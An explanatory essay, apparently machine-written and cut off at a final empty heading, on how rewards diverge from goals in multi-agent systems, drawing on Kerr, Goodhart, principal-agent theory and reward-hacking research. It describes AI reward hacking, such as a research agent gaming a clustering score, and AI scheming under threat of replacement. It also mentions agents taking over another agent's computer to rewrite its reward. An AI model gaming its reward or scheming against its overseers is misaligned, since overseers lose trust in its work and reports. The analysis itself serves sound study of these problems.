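# Incentive design in multi-agent systems: how rewards and penalties diverge from the goals they stand for

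## How does a reward or a penalty stand in for a goal?

Incentive design means choosing rewards and penalties so that other people, firms or machines bring about some result. Whoever chooses the rewards and penalties is the designer (economists say "principal"), whoever acts under them is an agent, and the result the designer wants from the whole system is the goal. Designers can rarely reward or penalize the goal itself, so they attach rewards and penalties to a measured quantity, called a proxy. A school board that wants educated children pays for test scores, and a city that wants safe roads fines drivers for a reading on a speed camera. This often works tolerably, but when it fails, agents do well on the proxy while progress toward the goal stalls or reverses. A scheme with many agents can fail in more ways, because one agent's reward may depend on what the others do.

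At a company's support desk, for example, the manager is the designer, and three agents answer customers: Ana, Ben and an AI system. The manager's goal is for customers' problems to stay solved. Nobody at the desk can observe that directly, so the manager pays 2 dollars for every ticket an agent closes and deducts 5 dollars for every complaint. Closed tickets and complaints are both proxies for the goal. The deduction is a sanction, a penalty for a detected violation. The rule that turns the two counts into pay is the incentive scheme.

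### From the goal to what agents do

The manager's goal influences Ana's behaviour indirectly. A measure stands for the goal, a reward or penalty depends on the measure, and Ana responds to the reward or penalty. Part of what the manager wants can be lost at each step.

A measure differs from its goal by what it leaves out. A count of closed support tickets includes customers who gave up as well as customers whose printers now work. A count of complaints misses mistakes that customers don't notice or don't mind. Kerr (1995), in *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, describes an American insurance company whose claims division judged accuracy by counting returned checks and letters of complaint. Policyholders who received too little wrote angry letters, but many who received too much kept quiet. New staff soon learned the rule "When in doubt, pay it out!" Writing to a doctor for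 clarification would have hurt another of the firm's measures, the share of claims it paid within two days.

Once a measure is chosen, the size and terms of the payment can still separate the reward from the goal, though a weak incentive on a bad measure does less harm than a strong one. The same insurer gave a 5 percent raise to outstanding workers (at most two per section), 4 percent to nearly everyone else, and 3 percent to people whose negligence might have cost them their jobs at another firm. However, three absences or late arrivals within six months forfeited the whole raise. Accuracy was therefore worth about one percent of salary and attendance four or five, and the firm got attendance. Kerr says the raises made the overpayment problem worse, but his own account suggests the opposite, since with only one percent at stake many employees ignored the pay-it-out rule.

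The last link is from reward to behaviour. An agent has to know about the reward, want it and have some way to earn it, and the easiest way may be one the designer did not foresee. The insurer counted absences, not days, so a worker close to the limit could stay home sick until an earlier absence was more than six months old. Raising one's reward in a way that does not serve the goal is called gaming, or reward hacking when an AI system does it. At the support desk, Ana can earn 2 dollars by spending twenty minutes on a broken printer, or by spending one minute closing the ticket of a customer who has stopped replying. If enough effort moves to the one-minute tickets, the desk reaches divergence, the state in which raising the proxy no longer advances the goal, or sets it back. How soon that happens depends on how closely the measure tracks the goal and how hard the agents try to raise the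 measure.

Penalties stand in for goals in the same way. Kerr argues that a heavy penalty on one kind of error leads to more of the other kind. A doctor who tells a sick patient that all is well risks guilt, embarrassment and a lawsuit, while one who tells a healthy patient to come back for treatment risks much less and may earn more.

A bad scheme may have less effect than its results suggest, though. Kerr reports that Broward County in Florida paid court-appointed psychiatrists $325 for finding a person mentally incapacitated and $125 for finding them competent. Of 598 cases completed in 1993, 570 ended in a finding of incapacity. The fees were plainly perverse, but these figures don't show how many verdicts they changed. Kerr gives no figure for a county with equal fees, and families presumably seldom start such cases against people who are obviously fine.

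### Why designers settle for a proxy

Sometimes the goal costs too much to observe. The manager could find out whether Ben's answer was right only by paying a specialist to work through the customer's problem again. Sometimes the result is known too late. A badly served customer may leave a year from now, but Ben wants to be paid on Friday. Kerr's list of common follies includes companies that hope for long-term growth but reward quarterly earnings.

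The goal may also be a joint result. Ben closes a ticket in five minutes because Ana wrote up the fix last month, but the ticket system credits only Ben. A college basketball player who passes instead of shooting has the same problem as Ana, since passing does little for the scoring statistics that professional teams look at.

Kerr adds some less flattering reasons. Managers like simple numbers and overrate whatever is easy to see. Some also get exactly the behaviour they want while claiming to want something else. Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, are more charitable. They argue that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that a reward that looks inconsistent can be a sensible way to do it. This makes a scheme hard to diagnose from outside. A manager who pays for speed while preaching care may have made a mistake,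 or may want both and have judged that people need less reward for taking care.

### Kerr and Goodhart, 1975

Kerr's 1975 essay starts from the premise that people find out what brings rewards and then do that, or at least pretend to. Kerr allowed that some soldiers are patriotic and some employees care about their work whatever the scheme pays; in those cases the person handing out rewards is "only a fortunate bystander". Later readers dropped some of that caution. *On the folly of hoping for A* (2008) criticises much accounting research for treating measurement and pay as enough to produce the behaviour a firm wants.

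The British economist Charles Goodhart made a related remark in the same year, at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney. Central banks wanted to control inflation but could not set it directly, so in the early 1970s many began to target a measure of the money supply that had until then moved steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. An oil shock and a property bust could explain some of this, but Goodhart recalls, in a first-person account that circulates online as *Goodhart's law* (2018), being struck that the breakdown looked worst for whichever measure a country had picked as its target. Goodhart told the conference that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...".

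Goodhart meant this as a "humorous, throwaway line" and based it on only limited observation. The best-known wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing in 1997 about audit in British universities in *‘Improving ratings’*: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Her version is absolute, whereas Goodhart described a tendency under pressure, so some measures may remain reliable. Goodhart also noted that designers have incentives of their own, which the slogan omits. An authority that has announced a target wants to show success, and may overlook manipulation to claim it. A support manager who reports closed tickets to the board has little reason to look hard at how Ana closes them.

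### Hidden action and hidden information

Economists have studied the difficulty of designing incentives since the 1970s as the principal–agent problem. They distinguish two things the designer may be unable to observe. Hidden action, or moral hazard, is what an agent does after the work starts. For example, a manager cannot tell whether an employee is thinking about a task or looking out of the window. Hidden information, or adverse selection, is what an agent already knows before the deal, as when the seller of a used car knows the condition of the gearbox and the buyer does not.

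Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, illustrate hidden action with a gold mine. The employer cannot see whether the miner works hard, only whether the miner finds gold. Hard work gives a good find (worth 2,000 dollars) two times in three and a poor one (500 dollars) otherwise. Slack work reverses the odds. Under a fixed wage the miner bears the cost of effort and gains nothing from it, so the miner slacks, the employer offers the lowest wage possible, zero, and expected profit is 1,000 dollars. Now let the employer pay a bonus $w$ for a good find only. If effort costs the miner $c$, hard work is worthwhile when

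$$\tfrac{2}{3}w - c \ \ge\ \tfrac{1}{3}w, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad w \ge 3c.$$

Rauba and colleagues set the bonus at 100 dollars, which raises expected profit to about 1,433. (If their stated effort cost of 10 is in dollars, a bonus of only 30 would be needed.) Everyone does better, but the employer still pays for gold rather than effort, so a third of the time a hard-working miner finds little and earns nothing.

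Rauba and colleagues' larger claim is that teams of AI agents have this same structure. In a typical team, one language model splits a task into parts, hands them to other models and combines the results. The supervising model doesn't see everything its subordinates see, because each reads its own documents, uses its own tools and may pass on only a summary of its reasoning. Showing the supervisor everything would overflow its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. A human supervisor would run out of time instead. Rauba and colleagues argue that better technology won't remove this limit, because a supervisor who had to check everything would have little reason to delegate.

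AI teams have plenty of hidden information, but the argument also depends on a conflict of goals. Rauba and colleagues use the example of scheming, the covert pursuit by an AI system of goals its designer does not share. In economists' terms, a model that quietly works against its instructions today is taking hidden action, while a model that behaves well to win trust it will later abuse is hiding its type, like the seller of the bad car. The evidence they cite comes largely from simulations that put a model under pressure, for instance by threatening to replace it, so it leaves open how often such conflicts arise in ordinary work. But the framework hardly depends on scheming, because a poor proxy is enough to create a conflict of goals. Ana has no secret agenda, but her goals conflict with her manager's because the manager pays her by the ticket.

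Principal–agent theory also makes a more doubtful assumption, that the agent responds to payment. Rauba and colleagues defend it on the ground that developers train AI agents to optimise objective functions. But an agent trained this way will not necessarily pursue whatever bonus a manager offers.

### How an incentive reaches an AI agent

What would it mean, then, to pay the support desk's AI system? A designer has four quite different routes.

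During training, the designer scores the system's outputs, and an algorithm adjusts the system's internal numbers so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. This can work without the system having any information about the score. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, uses $r^*$ for the developers' true objective and $\tilde r$ for the score they actually use, which they build from human ratings, labels by other AI systems or automatic checks. The score is misspecified if it ranks outputs differently from $r^*$. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) points out that the trained system also does not fully satisfy the objective it was trained on. If the AI system closes tickets too early, the cause may be the score or the learning, and the behaviour alone is not enough to tell which.

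A manager can state a reward or penalty in an agent's prompt, for example by writing "your bonus depends on this." Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, tested this on 60 automatically checked office tasks. Agents succeeded 87 percent of the time when told that their bonus and continued employment depended on success, and 90 percent of the time without that message, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.62). However, the test had little chance of detecting a benefit, because the models already succeeded every time on three of the four kinds of task, and only the 15 scheduling tasks left room for improvement.

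An AI agent can actually hold a budget of computing time, memory or permission to use certain tools, and a designer can make that budget depend on past results. Su also gave some agents more resources, and success on the scheduling tasks rose from 60 to 100 percent. Those agents got a stronger model and a second attempt with feedback, so the result shows that better tools help, but not that agents try harder to keep or enlarge their budgets. Su's evidence for that comes from a simulation in which the response to incentives is programmed in.

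Suppose the manager runs ten versions of the AI system with different instructions, and each month copies the ones that closed the most tickets and deletes the rest. This selection works even if no version has a goal or any information about the contest. After a few rounds, the remaining versions will be ones that close many tickets, by whatever means.

Su states that if two incentive schemes give an agent the same available actions and the same payoff from each action, the agent's best choice is the same under both. Su rightly calls this trivial, but it is a useful test of whether an incentive can affect a decision. A bonus mentioned in the prompt changes at most what the agent believes. A spending limit that no software enforces changes nothing, and neither does a memo about bonuses that Ana never opens. Training and selection can affect behavior without changing the available actions or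 payoffs, because they change which agent makes the decision.

### Two agents and one payoff table

So far each agent could have been working alone. Suppose the manager now gives Ana and Ben a shared bonus for the desk's results. Each has solved a tricky problem and can choose whether to write up the fix in the desk's manual. Writing it up takes effort that the writer counts as a loss of 3. Each write-up adds 4 to the bonus, which the two split evenly.

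| | Ben writes | Ben skips |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana writes** | Ana 1, Ben 1 | Ana −1, Ben 2 |
| **Ana skips** | Ana 2, Ben −1 | Ana 0, Ben 0 |

If Ben writes, Ana gets 2 by skipping and 1 by writing. If Ben skips, Ana gets 0 by skipping and −1 by writing. Ana does better by skipping either way, and so does Ben. Both skipping is therefore a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no agent gains by changing its own choice alone. The survey *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Hao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) measures how far a situation is from a Nash equilibrium by each agent's deviation gain, the most it could add to its reward by switching while the others stay put. For both Ana and Ben, the deviation gain is 1 when both write and zero when both skip.

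Yet both agents would prefer the outcome in the top left corner to the one in the bottom right. This is a social dilemma, a situation in which each agent gains by making a choice that leaves all of them worse off if everyone makes it. The agent who skips while the other writes is free-riding, which means sharing in a group's result without contributing to it.

The shared bonus is a good measure, since it goes up exactly when the manual gets better, yet the manual still stays empty. Getting each agent's reward to agree with the group's goal is a separate problem from choosing a good measure, although the two often interact. The manager could pay a personal bonus of 2 for each write-up. Writing would then beat skipping whatever the other agent does, because the writer would collect 2 from the shared bonus and 2 from the personal one for effort worth 3. But the manager would be paying the personal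 bonus whether or not the entry was useful. A useful entry would net its writer 1, while an empty one, which takes no effort, would net 2.

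## When does paying for a measure pull effort away from the goal?

Ana works at a support desk, and she closes no tickets while she is writing up a fix for the manual. Her manager can count tickets but has no good way to tell how useful a write-up is. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out how much a manager should pay per ticket in jobs of this kind, and the best amount can be zero.

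### Tasks that compete for the same effort

Holmstrom and Milgrom's leading example was a dispute over paying American teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to give up on curiosity, creative thinking and writing to drill the basic skills on the test, and thought a fixed wage would be better. A model with a single task can't represent the opponents' worry, because any extra effort goes toward the goal. Holmstrom and Milgrom therefore let the agent divide effort between a task the designer can measure and one the designer can't.

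Let $B_1$ be what the designer gains from one more unit of measured work, and $B_2$ the gain from one more unit of unmeasured work. Let $d$ be the amount of unmeasured work the agent drops for each extra unit of measured work. If the measure is free of noise, the best rate of pay for the measured task is

$$\alpha = B_1 - d\,B_2.$$

Holmstrom and Milgrom write $d$, the number of write-ups Ana drops for each extra ticket she closes, as $C_{12}/C_{22}$, a ratio of second derivatives of her cost of effort. Suppose one more closed ticket is worth 3 to the manager and one more write-up is worth 4. If Ana drops half a write-up for every extra ticket, the manager should pay 3 − (4 × 0.5) = 1 per ticket, a third of what the ticket is worth. If she drops three quarters of a write-up, the best rate is zero. If she drops more than that, the manager should charge her for closing tickets. These rates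 assume the ticket count is perfectly accurate. If it were noisy and Ana disliked risk, the best rate would be closer to zero.

Work on one task can also make another easier. If teaching basic skills makes the harder ones easier to teach, $d$ is negative, and the designer should pay more for the measured task than it is worth by itself.

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's home remodelling example, a homeowner can check whether the contractor finishes on time but can't measure courtesy or attention to detail, and a job done without care is worthless. The contractor cares how many hours he works, but not which task they go to. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, therefore moves all his effort to punctuality. Under a fixed wage, he is still willing to work up to some point and has no reason to favour either task, so he divides his time as the homeowner asks. The fixed wage is therefore best, even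 if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

A fixed wage can work only if the employee is willing to do some work without a bonus. The miner in Rauba and colleagues' gold-mine example would do no work without one, which is why a fixed wage failed there. The all-or-nothing switch depends on the two tasks being perfect substitutes. With a more general cost of effort, the best bonus for an employee may be small instead of zero.

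As evidence, Holmstrom and Milgrom cite American electronics firms, some of which employ their own salespeople in one district and use independent agents in another. Anderson and Schmittlein found that the best predictor of a firm using its own salespeople was how hard it was to measure what each one sold. Holmstrom and Milgrom also cite fast-food chains, where franchisees keep at least 90 percent of sales while managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit bonus. Both patterns fit the theory, but neither is a strong test of it. A chain might franchise simply to raise money, for example.

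When a designer has more than one agent, Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend giving the easily measured tasks to one and the hard-to-measure tasks to another. Ana could close tickets on commission while Ben writes the manual for a fixed wage, with no tickets to take his time away from it. A second agent makes the problem easier if the tasks can be separated. That may not be possible at the support desk, since the person who knows the fix is usually the one who closed the ticket.

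### A measure that points in a different direction

A measure can also misdirect effort when the tasks don't compete. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes a performance measure by two properties. Risk comes from noise, the part of the measure that the agent can't control. Distortion is a mismatch between an action's effect on the measure and its effect on the goal. In Baker's 1992 model, the agent knows more than the designer about the circumstances of each decision, and works hard in the wrong circumstances. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that a plan for what to do in each circumstance is mathematically equivalent to a list of efforts on different tasks, so this section refers only to tasks.

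The simplest version, without noise, takes only a little vector arithmetic. Ana chooses how much of two actions to do, $a = (a_1, a_2)$. The goal is $f \cdot a = f_1a_1 + f_2a_2$, and the measure is $p \cdot a$. The manager pays $b$ per unit of the measure, and Ana's effort costs her $\tfrac{1}{2}|a|^2$. She maximises $b\,p \cdot a - \tfrac{1}{2}|a|^2$, which gives

$$a = bp.$$

She does each action in proportion to its effect on the measure, and $f$ plays no part in her choice. The surplus, meaning the goal minus the cost of effort, is

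$$S(b) = b\,(f \cdot p) - \tfrac{1}{2}b^2|p|^2,$$

and it is largest when $b = f \cdot p/|p|^2$. (The manager should care about the cost of effort because Ana will leave if her pay doesn't cover it.) If Ana worked for the goal itself she would choose $a = f$, for a surplus of $\tfrac{1}{2}|f|^2$. Dividing the best surplus under the measure by this ideal gives

$$\frac{(f \cdot p)^2}{|f|^2|p|^2} = \cos^2\theta,$$

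where $\theta$ is the angle between $f$ and $p$. Multiplying the measure by ten changes nothing, because the manager can divide the rate by ten. Only the direction counts.

Suppose both actions matter equally, so $f = (1,1)$.

| Measure $p$ | Best rate $b$ | Ana's effort at that rate | Share of ideal surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | (1, 1) | 100% |
| (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | 50% |
| (3, −2) | 1/13 | (3/13, −2/13) | about 4% |

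In the middle row, the measure covers only half the job. Ana never does the other half, but the bonus is still well worth paying. The last row is much worse. Suppose the first action is answering tickets and the second is preventing problems before they reach the desk. Prevention helps customers as much as answering does, but each unit of it removes two tickets that Ana would have earned money on. So she does a negative amount of prevention, perhaps by applying quick patches that fail again next week.

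The surplus is now $b - 6.5b^2$. Its maximum is 1/26, at $b = 1/13$, and it turns negative once $b$ passes 2/13, so above that rate the manager would be better off with no bonus. At $b = 1$ customers gain 1 and the cost of Ana's effort is 6.5. The loss is easy to miss because the measure and the goal are positively aligned ($f \cdot p = 1$), and the benefit to customers, $f \cdot a = b$, keeps rising with the rate of pay. A manager who watched only the customers would see steady improvement and keep raising the bonus, while Ana put more work into creating tickets and then answering them.

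A rule against negative prevention can raise the surplus more than a better rate can. If the manager could reliably enforce it on Ana, the surplus would be $3b - 4.5b^2$, which reaches half the ideal at $b = 1/3$, as in the middle row. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue more generally that restricting what an agent may do can substitute for rewards when performance is hard to measure.

The angle $\theta$ is different from the correlation between closed tickets and happy customers in past records. A month of easy printer faults increases both, so they can rise and fall together for years even while Ana's own choices increase one at the expense of the other.

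### Can any measure be safe to maximise?

A designer might settle for less than a perfect measure, and ask only that raising it never lowers the goal. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, investigated when this is possible for AI systems that learn from rewards. In their setting an agent moves among finitely many states and chooses among finitely many actions. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and $J(\pi)$ is the total reward to expect from it, with later rewards discounted. Two reward functions are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies $\Pi$, if $\Pi$ contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

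$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

Otherwise they are unhackable. A reward function is trivial on $\Pi$ if it gives every policy in $\Pi$ the same value, and two reward functions are equivalent on $\Pi$ if they rank the policies in $\Pi$ the same way.

Their main theorem is that, in any such environment, if $\Pi$ contains an open set, then two reward functions that are both unhackable and non-trivial on $\Pi$ must be equivalent on $\Pi$. Containing an open set means, roughly, that somewhere in $\Pi$ the agent can adjust all its action probabilities slightly in any direction. The set of all policies qualifies. So does the set of policies that come within some fixed margin of the best score, so it doesn't help to consider only good policies. (The paper's abstract is stronger than the theorem. It has unhackability on the set of all policies only where one reward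 function is constant, and omits the equivalent case.)

We can see why using Baker's arrows. Expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state, so a reward function defines a direction, like $f$ or $p$. Unless two reward functions point in the same direction, some small change in those frequencies raises expected reward under one and lowers it under the other.

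The conclusion changes when the set of policies is finite. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any true reward, and any finite set containing at least two policies whose behavior differs, there is a non-trivial unhackable proxy that is not equivalent to the true reward. Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the robot gets a reward of 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, no change of plan can raise its reward while leaving fewer rooms clean. If it gets a reward only for the attic, it can raise its reward by cleaning the attic instead of the other two rooms, which leaves fewer rooms clean.

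The safe version holds only while the robot makes yes-or-no choices. Suppose it can clean a room on only some days, and it now cleans the kitchen every day and the attic every second day. The owner gets 1.5 clean rooms a day on average, and the robot gets a reward of 0.5. If the robot switches to cleaning only the attic, every day, its reward doubles to 1, but the owner gets only one clean room a day.

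Skalse and colleagues' definition is very strict, since a proxy is hackable if it reverses the true ranking of even one pair of policies, even if no learning process would ever move from one to the other. They call hackability "far from a guarantee of hacking", and cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimising a deliberately flawed reward led to hacking in five of nine settings. Laidlaw and colleagues later proposed a less strict definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts. Under this definition, a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy, such as the system's current behaviour, is hackable if the policy that maximises the proxy does worse on the true reward than the reference policy did. This is closer to what a manager wants to know, which is whether the bonus will leave the desk worse off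 than before.

### Evaluations that leave something out

If almost any proxy can go wrong somewhere, it would help to predict where. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that an AI agent will always put too little effort into the qualities its evaluation doesn't cover, whatever the training method. They adapt Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. Work has $N$ qualities, and the evaluation covers $K$ of them. The agent has a fixed budget of effort, and each quality improves with effort at a diminishing rate. The agent acts as if quality $i$ had the weight

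$$\lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)w_i,$$

where $w_i$ is its true importance to the designer, $r_i$ is its weight in the reward (zero if the evaluation omits it), and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is how far the reward drives behaviour as opposed to the designer's own objective. Relative to their true importance, the omitted qualities have the lowest weights of all. They never get more effort than they would ideally, and the work as a whole is worth less than it could be.

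Suppose three qualities matter equally ($w_i = 1$), quality grows with the square root of effort, and $\lambda$ is one half. The reward weights are 1.2, 3 and 0. The agent's weights are therefore 1.1, 2 and 0.5, and it divides its effort in proportion to their squares, giving the qualities 22, 73 and 5 percent. Ideally each would get a third. The omitted quality gets the least effort, as Wang and Huang predict. But the example contradicts one of their corollaries, that a quality gets too much effort whenever its reward weight exceeds its true weight. The first quality has a reward weight of 1.2 and a true weight of 1, yet it gets a third less effort than it ideally would because the second quality's reward weight is so much higher.

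Wang and Huang chose their axioms so that no alignment researcher could deny them. The axiom on evaluation is that the evaluation has fewer dimensions than quality does, but their proof also needs the reward to give some qualities no weight at all. A single overall score has one dimension, yet if it weighted every quality correctly, the agent would have no reason to neglect any of them. The designer's own objective in the model is such a score. Wang and Huang reject this solution because one score can control only one direction of quality. They are right about that, but one direction is enough if it is the right one, as in the top row of the table above. Their argument therefore shows that evaluations distort effort when they give some qualities no weight, not that every finite evaluation must. Whether real evaluations omit qualities in this way is an empirical question, though not a difficult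 one.

The result also depends on the fixed effort budget. In this model the agent always uses all its effort, and with $\lambda = 0$ it allocates that effort ideally, so the reward can only do harm. This leaves out the ordinary reason to pay a bonus, which is to get more work or better-directed work than the agent would otherwise do. By contrast, in Baker's middle row, a measure that obviously misses part of the goal still achieves half the ideal surplus, compared with none without a bonus.

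The model also assumes that effort on one quality improves only that quality. Wang and Huang concede that careful reasoning may improve both accuracy and coherence, and that effort on a covered quality can improve an uncovered one. They argue that this reduces the shortfall but doesn't eliminate it.

For AI agents that use tools, Wang and Huang assume that each tool adds a quality to check, and that a constant share of the pairs of tools add another, such as whether one tool's output is suitable input for the next. If every pair counts, 10 tools bring 55 qualities and 100 tools bring 5,050. An evaluation team that can check ten qualities per tool can cover all of them at 10 tools but only about a fifth at 100. However, the share of pairs that interact could well fall as the number of tools grows, since some tools, such as a calculator and a calendar, may have little to do with each other.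 Checking a smaller share of the qualities also doesn't necessarily mean covering a smaller share of the value, because the unchecked qualities may hardly matter.

### When the link between measure and goal changes

In all these models, the relation between the measure and the goal stays fixed while agents respond to it. But Goodhart's remark was about relations that collapse once people try to use them for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this can happen.

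Regressional Goodhart is the mildest form. A measure equals the goal plus some noise, so selecting the highest scores also selects for high noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. If skill and luck contribute equally to the spread of scores on some test, and both follow a bell curve, candidates who score ten points above the mean are on average only five points above it in skill. The top scorer is still the best choice, and a designer who expects the shortfall can allow for it. But this depends on how often the noise is extreme. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Which form applies depends on the tails of the gap between measure and goal, and the strong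 form becomes more likely when very large gaps are not very rare.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation moves a system outside the range where anyone has checked the relation between the measure and the goal. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes an AI research agent that sorted items into a hierarchy of clusters and was scored on how coherent the clusters were. The agent found that more and smaller clusters always scored better, until the deep levels of the hierarchy held single-item clusters, which are perfectly coherent but useless. The developers limited the number of levels and added a measure of usability, but in 15 runs the agent never met all three usability criteria at once, and the developers concluded that the criteria conflict. This kind of failure is a reason to stop optimising early. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and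 Catastrophe*, set out conditions under which a highly capable AI system with a fixed, outcome-based objective causes catastrophe, while a suitably limited one does valuable work.

Causal Goodhart occurs when a designer tries to advance a goal by changing a measure that correlates with it but doesn't cause it. In a hypothetical case from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), informative answers tend to be both long and good, so a model that scores answers learns to favour length. A language model trained on those scores would write longer answers that are no better.

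Adversarial Goodhart needs a second party with its own aims. The usual example, which Manheim and Garrabrant call "supposed", is that British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. Holmstrom and Milgrom give a more specific case from 1989, when a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, was caught giving her geography students answers to the statewide test of basic skills to improve her own performance rating. She found an action that moved the measure but had nothing to do with the goal, and that the designer probably hadn't considered. In the multitask model, by contrast, a teacher shifts effort from one part of teaching to another.

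### When other agents change the link

Manheim and Garrabrant also mention a builder who uses a map of wind speeds to choose a site for windmills. If enough windmills are built, they slow the wind and make the map wrong. A single builder can allow for this, but if ten owners each use the map and build a few windmills, none of them could find a mistake by looking only at their own.

Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, calls this sort of thing accidental steering, in which several agents together push a system somewhere that at least one of them didn't anticipate. In one of his models, each agent $i$ raises its own measure $x_i$, and the goal is

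$$G = \begin{cases} a + \sum_i x_i & \text{if } \sum_i x_i \le T\\[2pt] a - \sum_i x_i & \text{if } \sum_i x_i > T.\end{cases}$$

Suppose Ana, Ben and the AI system at the support desk can each pass hard tickets to a team of engineers who can handle ten a day. If each passes on three, the engineers can handle all nine. At four each, the total is twelve, the engineers' queue backs up and customers are worse off than if nobody had passed on anything. Yet each agent's own numbers look better at four than at three. This can happen even when the agents want the same thing, as they do in Manheim's model, because none of them sees the others' counts. Manheim's real examples include overfishing and two simple pricing programs on Amazon that reacted to each other until an ordinary biology book cost tens of millions of dollars.

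Manheim lists four more kinds of failure. In coordination failures, agents with compatible goals waste effort competing for a resource, as when scientists spend so much time applying for grants that they lose the research time the grants were meant to fund. In adversarial optimisation, one agent exploits its knowledge of another's measure. For example, the energy company Enron profited from electricity markets that set prices by a known formula, because a power plant's owner could move the price by timing the plant's maintenance. Agents can also feed others false or selective data, such as fake product reviews, or take over the computer another agent runs on and rewrite its reward. These last two are closer to computer security than to incentive design.

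The paper supports these claims with toy models and anecdotes, so it doesn't show how common each failure is. Manheim thought in 2018 that the cases so far had done little damage, but predicted that they would get worse as systems became more sophisticated. The failure in the threshold model, however, can occur even in simple systems, because it requires only a shared limit that nobody's measure includes.

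The warnings from single-agent theory mostly still apply when there are several agents. If everyone else's behaviour is held fixed, each agent faces a single-agent problem, so a measure that misdirects Ana when she works alone still misdirects her when Ben is there, as long as he doesn't change what he does. The theory's guarantees are less reliable with several agents, because each guarantee depends on the other agents' behaviour staying fixed.

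The cleaning robot in the earlier example makes yes-or-no choices and is rewarded for cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen. That reward was safe when the robot worked alone, but suppose a second robot now cleans the attic every day. If the first robot cleans only the kitchen, the house has two clean rooms and the robot earns nothing. If it cleans only the attic, the house has one clean room and the robot earns 1. The proxy has become hackable, although neither the owner's wishes nor the reward has changed. In Baker's terms, the second robot has changed the direction of $f$, because cleaning an already clean attic is worth nothing, while $p$ has not changed.

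A designer who tests a measure on one agent has tested it only against what the other agents were doing at the time. Wang and Huang leave the multi-agent case to future work, and Skalse and colleagues' theorems concern one agent in a fixed environment. Even a measure that stayed accurate as the agents adapted would not prevent the free-riding that left Ana and Ben's manual empty.

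## How can each agent's reward be made to agree with the group's goal?

Suppose four partners share the output of their business equally. Output is the sum of their efforts, and an effort of $a$ costs the partner who makes it $\tfrac{1}{2}a^2$, so the marginal cost of effort is $a$. The group does best if every partner works until the marginal cost equals the one unit of output that another unit of effort adds, at $a = 1$. Output is then 4, effort costs 2 in total, and the surplus is 2. But each partner gets only a quarter of the output they add, and therefore stops at $a = 1/4$. Output drops to 1, effort costs 1/8 in total, and the surplus is 0.875.

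The measure is accurate, as Ana and Ben's shared bonus was. The loss comes from the sharing, and it grows with the size of the group. Each of $n$ partners supplies $1/n$ of a unit, so total output is 1 for any $n$. The surplus is $1 - 1/(2n)$ out of a possible $n/2$, which for ten partners is 0.95 out of 5.

### Why a cleverer way of sharing doesn't help

*Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1981) proves that if partners observe only their total output, no rule that always divides exactly that output among them can make efficient effort a Nash equilibrium.

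Suppose all four partners work at $a = 1$ and one considers cutting back to 0.9. That saves 0.095 in effort and lowers output by 0.1. To make slacking unprofitable, the rule must cut the slacker's pay by at least 0.095. But nobody knows which partner slacked, so the rule must cut all four partners' pay by at least that much, a total of at least 0.38, when there is only 0.1 less to hand out. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004), a set of lecture notes that fills gaps in Holmstrom's proof, shows that the argument also covers rules under which pay jumps at some level of output.

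The solution is to distribute less than the team's full output. If each partner receives 0.9 when output reaches 4 and nothing when it falls short, slacking saves a partner at most 0.5 but forfeits 0.9, so efficient effort is an equilibrium. Someone outside the team must keep the remaining 0.4, and whatever the team produces when it falls short.

This arrangement is fragile. If output comes to 3.9, the outsider keeps all of it instead of 0.4, and so could profit by bribing one partner to slack. For the same reason, the remainder can't go to one of the four partners. Nobody working is also an equilibrium, because a lone worker would have to supply all four units, at a cost of 8, to earn 0.9.

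Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, showed that schemes of this kind don't generally produce efficient effort when the partners are risk-averse. But risk aversion makes another scheme possible, which Rasmusen calls a "massacre" contract. When output is low, it fines every partner except one chosen at random. That partner can collect the fines, so no money leaves the team. Partners who fear a likely fine more than they value an unlikely windfall will work to avoid low output.

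### Do AI agents hold back when their share is small?

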